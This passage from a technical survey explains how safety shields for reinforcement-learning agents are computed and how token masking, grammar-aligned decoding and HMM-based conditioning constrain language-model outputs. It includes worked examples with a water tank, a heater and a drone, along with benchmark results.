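The automaton describes the rule but not how fast the tank fills. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore combine it with a finite model of the environment, which lists the possible reactions to each action. Each state of the combined model pairs an automaton state with an environment state. The combined model for the tank has 602 states.

They treat the combined model as a game in which the controller chooses the actions and the environment may choose any reaction the model allows. A program starts with the set S₀ of all states that don't yet break the rule and shrinks it round by round:

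Sᵢ₊₁ = the states in Sᵢ with at least one action that keeps every possible next state in Sᵢ.

With levels in whole litres, the first round removes the states at 98 or 99 litres in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second. The second round removes the states at 96 or 97 litres in which it must stay open for two more seconds. These rounds also remove states near the bottom of the tank in which the valve must stay closed. The third round removes nothing, so the calculation stops. It always stops, because every earlier round removes at least one state.

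The remaining states are the *winning region*, from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in this region. It blocks opening the valve at 94 litres because the tank could reach 96 litres with two more seconds to wait before the valve may close. It also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres because the tank could run dry before the valve may open again.

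Engineers can store the allowed actions in a table, or as an OBDD over the bits of the state and the action. Neighbouring states often allow the same actions, which keeps the diagram small. For example, the condition "at most 93 litres" needs at most seven decision nodes, one for each bit of the level. The backward calculation can also work directly on these diagrams, which lets it handle many states at once.

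At runtime, the program updates the state after each step and looks up the allowed actions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses, from post-shields, which replace a forbidden action afterwards. Engineers can derive both from the same winning region. A post-shield also works with an already trained policy. If the policy ranks its options, the shield can choose the highest-ranked allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a policy trained with a post-shield may still propose forbidden actions, so engineers can't remove the shield after training.

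This construction also blocks no more than necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action the shield blocks, some environment consistent with the model would make a later violation possible whatever the agent did next. Cano Córdoba (2025) shows in *Towards Responsible AI* that rules outside the safety class may have no least restrictive shield. For example, an agent that repeatedly chooses a or b may be required to choose a at least once. Any correct shield must eventually force a if the agent keeps choosing b, but this interferes unnecessarily with an agent that would have chosen a one step later.

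### When no allowed action remains

A shield is *non-blocking* if it always leaves at least one allowed action. The winning region guarantees this if the system starts inside it, because each state in the region has an allowed action and every allowed action keeps the system in the region. Engineers can check the starting state before deployment.

If the starting state is outside the winning region, no controller can guarantee the rule, as *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds. Opening it could add 100 litres, so the controller could never open it safely, but if the valve stayed closed, the tank could eventually run dry. The winning region would be empty, and the engineers would have to change the rule or the tank.

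The condition also depends on the model. If a worn valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could raise the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so they count any reaction outside it as a win for the controller. After such a reaction, the shield allows every action, so a real system should treat the reaction as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

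### Limits on the probability of a violation

On an icy road, every action may carry a small risk of a crash. A classical shield would then block almost every action or have an empty winning region. Engineers can instead limit the probability of ever breaking the rule, for example to 5%. This requires a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

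*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a software library that computes the risk of each action in each state before training. The risk is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. At runtime, the shield masks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action exceeds it, the shield allows only the least risky ones, which keeps the system running but at a risk above the threshold.

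A risk threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one violation, even if it could have stopped taking risks after any step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that *δ-shields*, a common design that compares each action's risk with that of the safest option, don't guarantee a limit on the total risk either.

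They also prove that, once the rule permits some risk, a shield can't always be both safe and as permissive as possible. Suppose the wind blows a drone east or west with equal probability. Each side has a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash, and the overall limit is 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side, east or west, has a risk of 5% and is safe. A policy that takes the shortcut on whichever side the drone is blown to has a risk of 10%, which exceeds the limit.

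When the drone is in the east, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the west. Blocking the eastern shortcut interferes with the first safe policy, but allowing it means the shield has to block the western one, which interferes with the second.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for *saturated* shields, which can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, a shield that allows only the eastern shortcut is saturated. Their software starts with a classical shield and adds choices, one at a time, from a log of the agent's behaviour. After each addition, it computes the highest risk any allowed policy could have and keeps the addition only if this risk is within the limit.

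An online version collects the choices while the agent runs but updates the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, the shield could allow the eastern shortcut when the drone was in the east and the western one when it was in the west, for a total risk of 10%.

The table shows results for agents that pursue reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell for a shield gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of actions allowed. The δ-shield is a variant that adds a fixed margin to the lowest possible risk.

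| Model | States | No shield | Classical shield | δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 797 | 47.9% | 0% / 77.1% | 47.9% / about 100% | 9.7% / 90.8% |
| Drone delivery | 1,859 | 24.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / about 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Drone delivery, second version | about 87,000 | 91.2% | 0% / 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

The δ-shield had no effect on the risk in the first two models. In the third, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The slowest new shield handled about 700 queries a second on one processor core, including simulation time. All of these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are exact.

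*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) forbids one action at a time until the risk is within the limit, because finding the best set of actions to forbid is a combinatorial problem. If an agent can always halt, a shield that permits only halting is safe but useless. The method therefore starts with actions that a policy pursuing the task would rarely use, but where forbidding them reduces the risk a lot.

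### Risk budgets and uncertain probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict in the drone example by giving the agent a budget for the probability of a violation, which it must divide among the possible outcomes of each action before it learns which one occurs. With a budget of 5%, the drone can reserve 10% for the east and nothing for the west, or the reverse, because both plans average 5%. The agent's plan supplies the information about the other branch that was missing in Heck and colleagues' proof.

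Each outcome needs a risk budget at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from it. The agent can then always continue within its budget, so the shield is non-blocking. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that stays within its budget is safe. Under some further conditions, the best of these policies also earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy.

Their method doesn't need exact probabilities either. It uses a range for each probability and assumes that an adversary picks the worst values within those ranges. If 100 trials of a manoeuvre end without a crash, a simple estimate puts the risk at zero, but the 95% confidence interval they use extends to 3.6%. The ranges for all transitions must be correct together, so each has to be even wider. The final guarantee then holds with 95% confidence, so there is up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading and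 the guarantee is void.

In tests with three simulated environments, the robust shields met their safety targets. Shields based on simple estimates often missed them when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields earned less reward with few samples, and sometimes the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the target. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates. The method also needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state, between 10 and 20,000 times each in these tests. Samples alone can't rule out a rare transition, so engineers must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have.

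### Recovery with a backup policy

RECREG, the method Goodall and Belardinelli used for *Seaquest*, trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to avoid violations. Before carrying out each action the first policy chooses, the program estimates the probability of a violation if the backup took over right after it. If that probability exceeds the limit for the step, the backup chooses the action instead.

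The limits for all steps must add up to no more than the total limit. A 5% limit spread evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step. The guarantee depends on how the program obtains its estimates:

- **Known probabilities:** the program calculates the estimates exactly, so the limit holds from the first training step.
- **Probabilities learned from data:** the limit holds with high confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
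- **No model:** the program learns the estimates directly, and the guarantee applies only once they have converged.

The last two also assume that every excessive risk shows up within a fixed number of steps. For 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and a tolerance of 0.05%, the bound on "often enough" is around 4 × 10^10 trials of each action in each state, ignoring constant factors and a logarithm.

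In small simulated environments, RECREG nevertheless reached its safety target in almost all cases, and the exceptions were mostly in larger state spaces. When the probabilities were known, it earned more reward in all four environments tested than ProbShield, an earlier method that divides a budget among outcomes. In one environment, RECREG scored 26.3 and ProbShield scored 19.0. ProbShield is more permissive in theory, but it can earn less reward in practice because, as Goodall and Belardinelli explain, having to divide the budget gives the agent many more choices to learn about.

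For *Seaquest*, RECREG used neural networks to predict the game and the rule violations. It still had a few violations, and its guarantee would hold only if those predictions were accurate.

### The cost of building a shield

Like a circuit, a shield requires most of its computation before deployment, and each lookup takes a bounded time. The computation before deployment grows with the number of states in the combined model. If five tanks share a pump and a rule links them, the model can have 602^5, or about 8 × 10^13, states. If the tanks are independent, five separate shields with 602 states each are enough. TempestPy lists every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add methods that process sets of states together.

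Engineers can keep the model small by leaving out anything irrelevant to the rule. The model for the tank's shield can omit the heater's energy use, for instance, even though energy use determines the reward. Deciding what to leave out takes expertise, and the program that translates sensor readings into states of the model has to be correct too. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically for a family of grid games, but for other environments the user has to write it.

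Late sensor readings make a shield even harder to compute, because it has to allow for every state the system could have reached since the last reading. Cano Córdoba notes that the problem with delay is equivalent to an ordinary game with exponentially many states.

Continuous quantities such as speed and position cause a different problem. For general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, no algorithm can always decide whether an unsafe state is reachable. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool for such systems, divides the continuous states into cells and tests a finite number of points in each. The calculation is fully automatic but approximate, so it could miss a dangerous state between the tested points.

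## Masking a language model's tokens

A language model also acts step by step, with each token as an action, and can reach a point where no continuation satisfies the rule. A *token mask* prevents this as a pre-shield does. Before each token, a program works out which tokens leave the text *completable*, meaning at least one continuation would satisfy the rule. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them.

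Suppose a language model writes the heater's settings as three digits in the order H, V, A. The mask allows either 0 or 1 as the first digit, because 000 and 111 are valid outputs. After a 1, the mask removes 0, since no valid output starts with 10. After 11, it removes 0 again, so the output must be 111.

Masking needs no retraining, and commercial services such as OpenAI's use it. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that the usual test checks only whether a continuation of any length exists, so the text can still hit a token limit before it is complete.

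### From characters to tokens

Rules usually describe characters, but a token often contains several. If the heater model's vocabulary also has the tokens "10" and "11", the mask has to remove "10" at the start and keep "11". A simple program would test every token in the vocabulary at every step, which can mean more than 100,000 tests each time.

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, find the allowed tokens in advance for rules that a finite automaton can represent. For each token, their program starts from every automaton state that can read the token's first character and follows the automaton through the remaining characters. If the automaton can read them all, the program adds the token to the starting state's list. During generation, the program looks up the current state's list, which takes constant time on average, regardless of vocabulary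 size.

The paper's example is a rule for decimal numbers with a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the list of allowed tokens contains every token except "A". If the model picks ".2", the automaton moves to a state that allows only "42" and "1", because a number can't have a second decimal point.

If the automaton has dead ends, a token isn't necessarily valid just because the automaton can read all of it. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) states that a token is valid exactly when it leads to a live state, one from which the automaton can still accept. The index needs memory for every state, so the large automata described earlier are a problem here too.

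A mask that accepts only tokens ending exactly where an element of the grammar ends can force the model to write a text with an unusual sequence of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can substantially reduce accuracy. Its system, DOMINO, enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the model's choice of tokens.

### Grammars that need a stack

A finite automaton can't check brackets that can nest without limit, because it would need a separate state for each depth. Programming languages and JSON, a common text format for structured data, allow such nesting, so engineers describe them with a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules that can refer to one another and to themselves. A parser for such a grammar keeps a stack of the rules it has started but not finished. The stack can grow without limit, so no program can prepare a mask for every possible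 stack in advance.

*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work because the top of the stack is enough to decide on nearly all tokens. Suppose the model has written `["a`, which opens an array and then a string. More letters are valid wherever the string occurs, but the token `"]` closes both the string and the array, so it is valid only if the string is directly inside an array. For each position in the grammar, XGrammar decides in advance on the tokens it can, stores the results, and checks only the remaining tokens at runtime.

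With a JSON grammar and the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens depended on the rest of the stack. Checking in advance what can follow each rule reduced that number to 120. XGrammar stores either the accepted or the rejected tokens, whichever list is shorter, which cut the memory for the masks from 160 MB to 0.46 MB. These steps and other improvements reduced the time to compute a mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018 milliseconds.

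The CPU computes the mask while the GPU computes the token probabilities, so the mask rarely delays the model. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, generating a token took 6.2 milliseconds without XGrammar and 6.3 with it. For 16 simultaneous requests, the times were 9.0 and 9.2 milliseconds.

XGrammar prepares the whole grammar in advance, which works poorly for agents that call software tools, because each request may come with a different set of tools and each tool has its own input rules. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew 500 tools at random for each of 100 requests. No request could reuse another's complete grammar, but 95.6% of the grammars' parts had already occurred. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for the parts and reuses them across requests. It lets the model write freely until a tag marks the start of a tool call, then switches to that tool's grammar.

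It also computes many masks only when generation first reaches the relevant state. On a collection of about 11,000 JSON rule sets, this reduced preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds. Reusing parts and handling repetitions with a counter reduced preparation to 5.4 milliseconds and the time per mask to 126 microseconds. For tool calls, the total time was within 6% of generation without a mask. Because some compilation now happens while the system is running, engineers no longer know before deployment that all of it will succeed.

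The mask made every tool call well-formed, but not always correct. The share of correct calls rose from 45.6% to 86.4% with Llama-3.1-70B and from 6.1% to 32.8% with Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining calls had other errors, such as a wrong value in a valid field.

### How much of a rule the engines enforce

Engineers often write rules for JSON in *JSON Schema*, a language that can require certain fields, limit the length of a list or restrict a value to a range. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests six masking engines on 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software. An engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it, so the paper reports both the share of schemas each engine accepted and the share for which it then produced a valid output. The table shows both figures for three of the benchmark's collections of schemas.

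| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – / 90% | – / 38% | – / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 77% / 57% | 61% / 39% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 72% / 29% | 47% / 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |

OpenAI's engine ran with OpenAI's model and the other engines with a 1B Llama model, so their shares of valid outputs are not directly comparable. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the harder schemas but nearly always enforced those it accepted. Many of the other failures were timeouts rather than invalid outputs, especially for Outlines, the library that implements Willard and Louf's method.

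For safety, an engine's most important failure is letting an invalid output through. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar failed to block an invalid output at least once in 38 categories, Outlines in 8, llama.cpp in 7 and Guidance in 1. XGrammar almost never rejected a schema, but it evidently ignored many of the requirements it didn't support. These results are for early 2025 versions, and current ones may do better. A test suite can't show that an engine enforces a schema exactly, because a schema can allow infinitely many outputs. Geng and colleagues note that showing this would take formal verification. Engineers can still protect the system by checking each finished output with an ordinary schema validator.

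Speed differed just as much. Without a mask, the 8B Llama model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token. Outlines raised this to 30 to 47 milliseconds and needed several seconds to prepare each schema. Guidance lowered it to 6 to 10 milliseconds because it skips some of the model's steps. For example, when a schema requires a particular field name next, Guidance can insert it directly.

### Rules that grammars can't express

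A program can follow its language's grammar and still add a number to a date or use a variable that doesn't exist. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to rules about what a program means. In its introductory example, the model has to write a sum of odd integers with an even total. After "1+2", the mask has to block a second plus sign, which would leave the even number 2 in the sum, but allow another digit, because "1+221" is a valid answer.

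A *monitor* is a program that tests whether a text is completable. It is *sound* if every text it accepts is completable, and *complete* if it accepts every completable text. The whole decoder, the procedure that generates the output, is likewise sound if all its outputs obey the rule, and complete if it can produce every output that obeys the rule.

A decoder with an unsound monitor will still never return a forbidden output if it checks the finished text against the rule first. With that check, a monitor that accepts too much only leads the model into dead ends, where the decoder has to backtrack or give up. A monitor that rejects too much is also safe, but it makes some valid outputs impossible.

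A monitor can be both sound and complete for a single context-free grammar, but not, in general, for two grammars combined. A program can quickly check a finished text against both grammars, but no algorithm can decide for every pair whether any text satisfies both. Nagy and colleagues note that completability, meaning whether a partial output can be extended to one that satisfies the rules, is undecidable in general even when a program can check any finished output. For rules in propositional logic, completability is always decidable, but testing it requires solving SAT, which is hard in general. If the rules are compiled into a DNNF, each test takes time linear in the circuit's size.

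ChopChop uses a finite structure with loops to represent all programs that could complete the current text. The user supplies functions that remove programs that break the rule, and the tool tests whether any remain. For type safety in TypeScript, no monitor can be both sound and complete. Nagy and colleagues chose one that keeps every well-typed program but sometimes allows text that can't be completed into a well-typed program.

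ChopChop was tested on 72 programming tasks at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's choices are. CodeLlama-13B produced a program that compiled in 259 of 360 runs without a mask and in 319 with ChopChop. A sound decoder fails only by returning nothing, so most of the 41 failed ChopChop runs presumably reached the limit on time or tokens. The check added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the 81 that the model itself needed on the same hardware.

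In one run with only a grammar mask, the model declared a variable constant and later tried to change it. A type check would have blocked the change but not the declaration, since the program could still have been completed without changing the variable. Nagy and colleagues observed that models rarely recover from such a conflict and may fill the remaining space with comments or blank lines.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

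Masking differs from conditioning even with a perfect monitor. With the probabilities used earlier (0.6 for the heater, 0.5 for the vent and 0.9 for the alarm), both values of H can be completed without breaking the rule, so the mask leaves the first choice unchanged and the model writes H = 1 with probability 0.6. The rule then forces the other two digits, so the output 111 has probability 0.6. The three permitted outputs with the heater off share the remaining 0.4.

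| HVA | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.60 | 0.415 |
| 011 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| 001 | 0.18 | 0.277 |
| 000 | 0.02 | 0.031 |

The heater therefore runs in 60% of cases instead of 41.5%. The mask checks only whether a valid continuation exists, not how probable it is. After H = 1, the unmasked model would satisfy the rule only if it opened the vent and armed the alarm, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. After H = 0, it would satisfy the rule with probability 0.95. Exact conditioning multiplies the probability of each first choice by the corresponding number before rescaling, which gives 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 for the heater being on and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for it being off. Dividing 0.27 by the sum of these two products, 0.65, gives 0.415.

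The general formula makes the cause clearer. At each step, let L be the total probability of the tokens that the mask keeps. Masking divides by L at every step, so a complete output y has probability

P(y) / (L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ)

whereas conditioning divides every allowed output by the same Z. For 111, the three values of L are 1, 0.5 and 0.9. For 001, they are all 1. Masking therefore favours outputs whose beginnings lead mostly to forbidden text. The distortion also depends on the order of the choices. If the model wrote the vent's setting first, 111 would have probability 0.30, which is too low instead of too high.

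The effect can be much larger in real text. In *AdapTrack*, Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues (2025) had a model complete a call to a function that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version, and 19.21% to the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It assigned only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists but computes something else.

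The mask allowed the first token, "matrix", because some valid names start with it. The next choices led to "matrix_", where the model gave 99.59% to "rank". The mask removed that option, and most of the probability went to "power". The wrong function had a final probability of 57.70% and the correct one 20.12%, although without the mask the correct one was 96 times as likely as the wrong one. The output satisfied the rule that the function must exist, but a program using it would compute the wrong result.

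Masking can still improve results overall. In Geng and colleagues' tests, it raised an 8B model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. They also note that if a model starts to write "89,000" in one of these problems and the mask blocks the comma, the model may continue with another digit and produce "890000".

### Learning from blocked continuations

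To remove the distortion, the decoder needs the probability that the unmasked model would go on to obey the rule after each possible token, such as the 0.45 and 0.95 above. Park and colleagues, who introduced *grammar-aligned decoding* in 2024, call this probability the expected future grammaticality. Computing it exactly requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is intractable for a large language model.

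Their method, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples for the same prompt. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues explain that ASAp starts with an overestimate and subtracts the probability of every forbidden continuation it finds. For the heater, all estimates start at 1. If the first sample is 111, the program finds that V = 0 and then A = 0 are forbidden, so the estimate for H = 1 falls to 0.45. In the second sample, H = 1 has probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.4) = 0.403. Once a sample starts with 01, the estimate for H = 0 falls to 0.95 and the probabilities become exact.

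*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the number of forbidden continuations ASAp has to discover can grow exponentially with the length of the text, in which case ASAp is about as slow as rejection sampling. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the method can take thousands of samples to start converging. Its first sample for any prompt comes from the ordinary masked distribution, so ASAp can't help a system that answers each prompt only once.

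AdapTrack uses the same kind of estimate but can revise the text as it generates it. Each time it finds forbidden tokens, it recalculates the probabilities of the earlier choices and may go back and change them. If it starts with H = 1 and finds that V = 0 is forbidden, the estimate for H = 1 falls to 0.5, which lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.43. The program then keeps H = 1 with probability 0.43/0.6 = 0.71 and otherwise switches to H = 0. After it also finds that A = 0 is forbidden, a second random check lowers the probability of H = 1 to 0.40. The exact value is 0.415, and the two differ because the program has not yet found that 010 is also forbidden. The proof of correctness likewise covers only the relative probabilities of outputs explored during generation.

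In the PyTorch example, AdapTrack would keep "matrix" with a probability of only about 0.9%, so it would almost always go back and try another name. Yongmin Li and colleagues compared AdapTrack with masking on 419 functions whose names need a longer prefix in version 2 of the TensorFlow library. With the model DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, masking produced the correct name in 11.0% of cases and AdapTrack in 50.6%. On 1,000 real code files, with Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, masking scored 35.6% and AdapTrack 49.3%. The gains on general programming tasks were much smaller.

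AdapTrack called the model about 60% more often than masking did on the version 2 names and about 20% more often on the version 1 names. A single text can need many more calls, but most of the benefit remained when the program could backtrack by no more than a set limit of between two and eight tokens.

Yongmin Li and colleagues also measured how far each method's outputs were from the correctly conditioned distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence on four sets of problems. The divergence averaged 11.46 for masking, 11.90 for ASAp and 9.97 for AdapTrack. All three numbers include the same unknown constant, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Even with 2,000 samples per problem, ASAp was no closer on average than plain masking.

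### Weighting several texts

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, keep the mask but generate several texts, called particles, and correct their weights. Each particle's weight is the product of its values of L, exactly the factor by which masking has inflated its probability. If 1,000 particles for the heater matched the masked probabilities, the correction would look like this:

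| HVA | Particles | Weight of each | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 600 | 0.45 | 270 | 41.5% |
| 011 | 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 27.7% |
| 001 | 180 | 1 | 180 | 27.7% |
| 000 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 3.1% |

The program then picks one particle with probability proportional to its weight. The average weight, 0.65, is an estimate of Z. The weights require no extra calls to the model because the program already computes L when it rescales the tokens.

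Computing the weights only at the end wastes computation on texts that went wrong early. *Sequential Monte Carlo* therefore updates the weights during generation and occasionally replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. The weights can also include tests that take too long to run on every possible next token, such as executing a partly written program.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on goal inference, molecule design, database queries and Python code for data analysis. Small open models with this correction outperformed models more than eight times their size. The methods whose outputs were closest to the target distribution performed best, which suggests that correcting the probabilities contributed to the gains.

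The result is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and the model has to generate each one. A good output that the mask has made rare may not appear among them. In the PyTorch example, ten independent masked samples would include the correct name about 89% of the time. If its masked probability were 1%, the name would be absent from all ten 90% of the time, and weighting the samples could not recover it.

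*GrammarRL* (2026) moves the extra computation to training by using reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the mask. On a task called Gloss, its 1B model scored between 0.55 and 0.56 while generating a single text. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles scored 0.236, below the 0.339 that the model scored before this training by always choosing the most probable allowed token. But training changes the model's probabilities, so a higher score doesn't mean the outputs follow the original model's conditioned distribution.

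## Conditioning a language model through a simpler model

A mask keeps every token that can still lead to an allowed text, but exact conditioning also requires the probability that the model would go on to produce an allowed text after each token. ASAp, AdapTrack and sequential Monte Carlo correct for this using texts that the language model generates. Another approach trains a much simpler model to imitate the language model, then calculates the probability from the simpler model without generating any continuations.

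### Why the exact probability is intractable

For each possible next token x, the exact calculation used for the heater's three digits has the general form

P(x | text so far, rule) ∝ P(x | text so far) · P(rule | text so far, x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the model's ordinary output. The second is the total probability of all continuations that satisfy the rule. There are too many continuations to add up one by one. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, computes each token's probability from all the earlier tokens, so this sum doesn't break up into smaller sums.

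*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang et al., 2023) notes that conditioning is often intractable even when the rule only requires a keyword at the end of a sentence. Suppose a model writes random settings for n switches, then "yes" if they satisfy a given formula and "no" if they don't. Writing such a text is easy, because checking one combination of settings is easy. But the probability that the text ends in "yes" is the number of satisfying combinations divided by 2^n, so computing it is as hard as counting them. A DFA for the rule "the last word is yes" needs only two states, so the difficulty comes from the model, and compiling the rule can't remove it.

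### Replacing the language model in the sum

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is simple enough to make the sum tractable. At each step it is in one of h hidden states. It moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state, then emits a token with a probability that depends only on the new state. The text so far therefore affects the HMM's continuations only through the current hidden state.

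The 2023 paper introduced GeLaTo, which uses an HMM to enforce rules about keywords. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to any rule that a DFA can express, in a system called Ctrl-G. Both systems first *distil* the HMM from the language model. They generate many texts from the language model without any rule, then adjust the HMM's probabilities to make those texts as likely as possible. For TULU2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Ctrl-G used 5 million texts and an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. The same HMM works for every rule because distillation doesn't involve the rule.

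The next step combines the HMM with the DFA. Let B(t, z, s) be the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule if, after t tokens, the HMM is in state z and the DFA in state s. For a text of n tokens, a program computes these values backwards from the end:

- B(n, z, s) = 1 if s is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise
- B(t, z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(x | z′) · B(t + 1, z′, s′), summed over every next hidden state z′ and token x

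Here s′ is the state the DFA enters from s after reading x. Shorter texts end in padding tokens, so the calculation includes the length limit.

Suppose a controller writes a plan of three words, each either "heat" or "vent", and the rule requires "vent" at least once. The HMM has two hidden states, which we can call cold and stuffy. They are equally likely for the first word, and at each later step the HMM stays in its current state with probability 0.8. It writes "vent" with probability 0.1 when cold and 0.8 when stuffy. The backward calculation gives these values:

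| Words left | "Vent" already written | Not yet, cold | Not yet, stuffy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.439 | 0.809 |

For example, 0.24 is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8. If the first word is "heat", the HMM was in the cold state with probability 0.818, so the probability of satisfying the rule is 0.818 × 0.439 + 0.182 × 0.809 = 0.51. If the first word is "vent", that probability is 1.

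Suppose the language model gives "heat" a probability of 0.7 as the first word. A mask would leave this unchanged, since either word can begin an allowed plan. Ctrl-G multiplies 0.7 by 0.51 and 0.3 by 1, then rescales, which lowers the probability of "heat" to 0.54.

### What the HMM can and can't affect

The HMM only approximates the language model. If the language model itself would write "vent" later with probability 0.3 after starting with "heat", exact conditioning would lower the probability of "heat" to 0.41 instead of 0.54. An inaccurate HMM therefore distorts the distribution, but the output still satisfies the rule. After "heat heat", the DFA makes the table's value for a third "heat" zero in both hidden states, so the plan must end in "vent" whatever the HMM's probabilities are.

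The HMM can also wrongly give an allowed continuation zero probability, in which case the system may never write it. This error is safe, but it can exclude good outputs or leave the system with nothing to write.

If the language model is already fine-tuned to follow the rule, multiplying its prediction by the HMM's estimate would count the rule twice. GeLaTo instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the language model's prediction and the HMM's conditioned prediction. The guarantee still holds because, as long as the HMM has positive weight, the mean is zero wherever the HMM's conditioned prediction is zero.

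### Results with GeLaTo and Ctrl-G

On CommonGen, where a model must write a sentence using three to five given words in any grammatical form, GeLaTo and Ctrl-G always used all the words. GeLaTo's sentences became more similar to human-written ones as the HMM learned to imitate the language model better. Ctrl-G scored higher than GeLaTo with the same version of GPT-2, partly because its calculation runs better on a GPU, which allows a larger HMM.

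When a sentence had to end with "in the park", the masking library Guidance produced unrelated text with the phrase attached to the end. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park", because the HMM raised the probability of words that lead naturally to the phrase.

Zhang and colleagues also compared Ctrl-G, using TULU2-7B, with GPT-4 on continuing stories and inserting passages into them. The rules set the length, required certain phrases, or both. For each task, every system generated 128 texts and kept the most probable one. Ctrl-G followed the rules in every text, while GPT-4 followed them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Human judges, who didn't know the rules, rated the quality of GPT-4's continuations higher on average (4.40 out of 5, against 4.08 for Ctrl-G's). However, 92% of Ctrl-G's continuations both followed the rules and scored above 3, compared with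 56% of GPT-4's. For insertions, the shares were 79% and 24%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but current models still break rules given only in a prompt, as later results in this section show.

The backward calculation takes time proportional to n · m · h², where m is the number of edges in the DFA. For 32 tokens, 900 edges and 32,768 hidden states, that is about 3 × 10^13 operations. The measured time per token grew roughly in line with the size of the DFA.

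### Masks that respect the token limit

Dang and colleagues measured how often the token limit leaves a masked text incomplete. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate function calls of at most 128 tokens, with sequential Monte Carlo to correct the probabilities. Ordinary masking produced valid JSON in 95.26% of cases with 4 particles and in only 95.40% with 16. For calls in a Python-like format, the share rose from 98.12% with 4 particles to 99.20% with 16.

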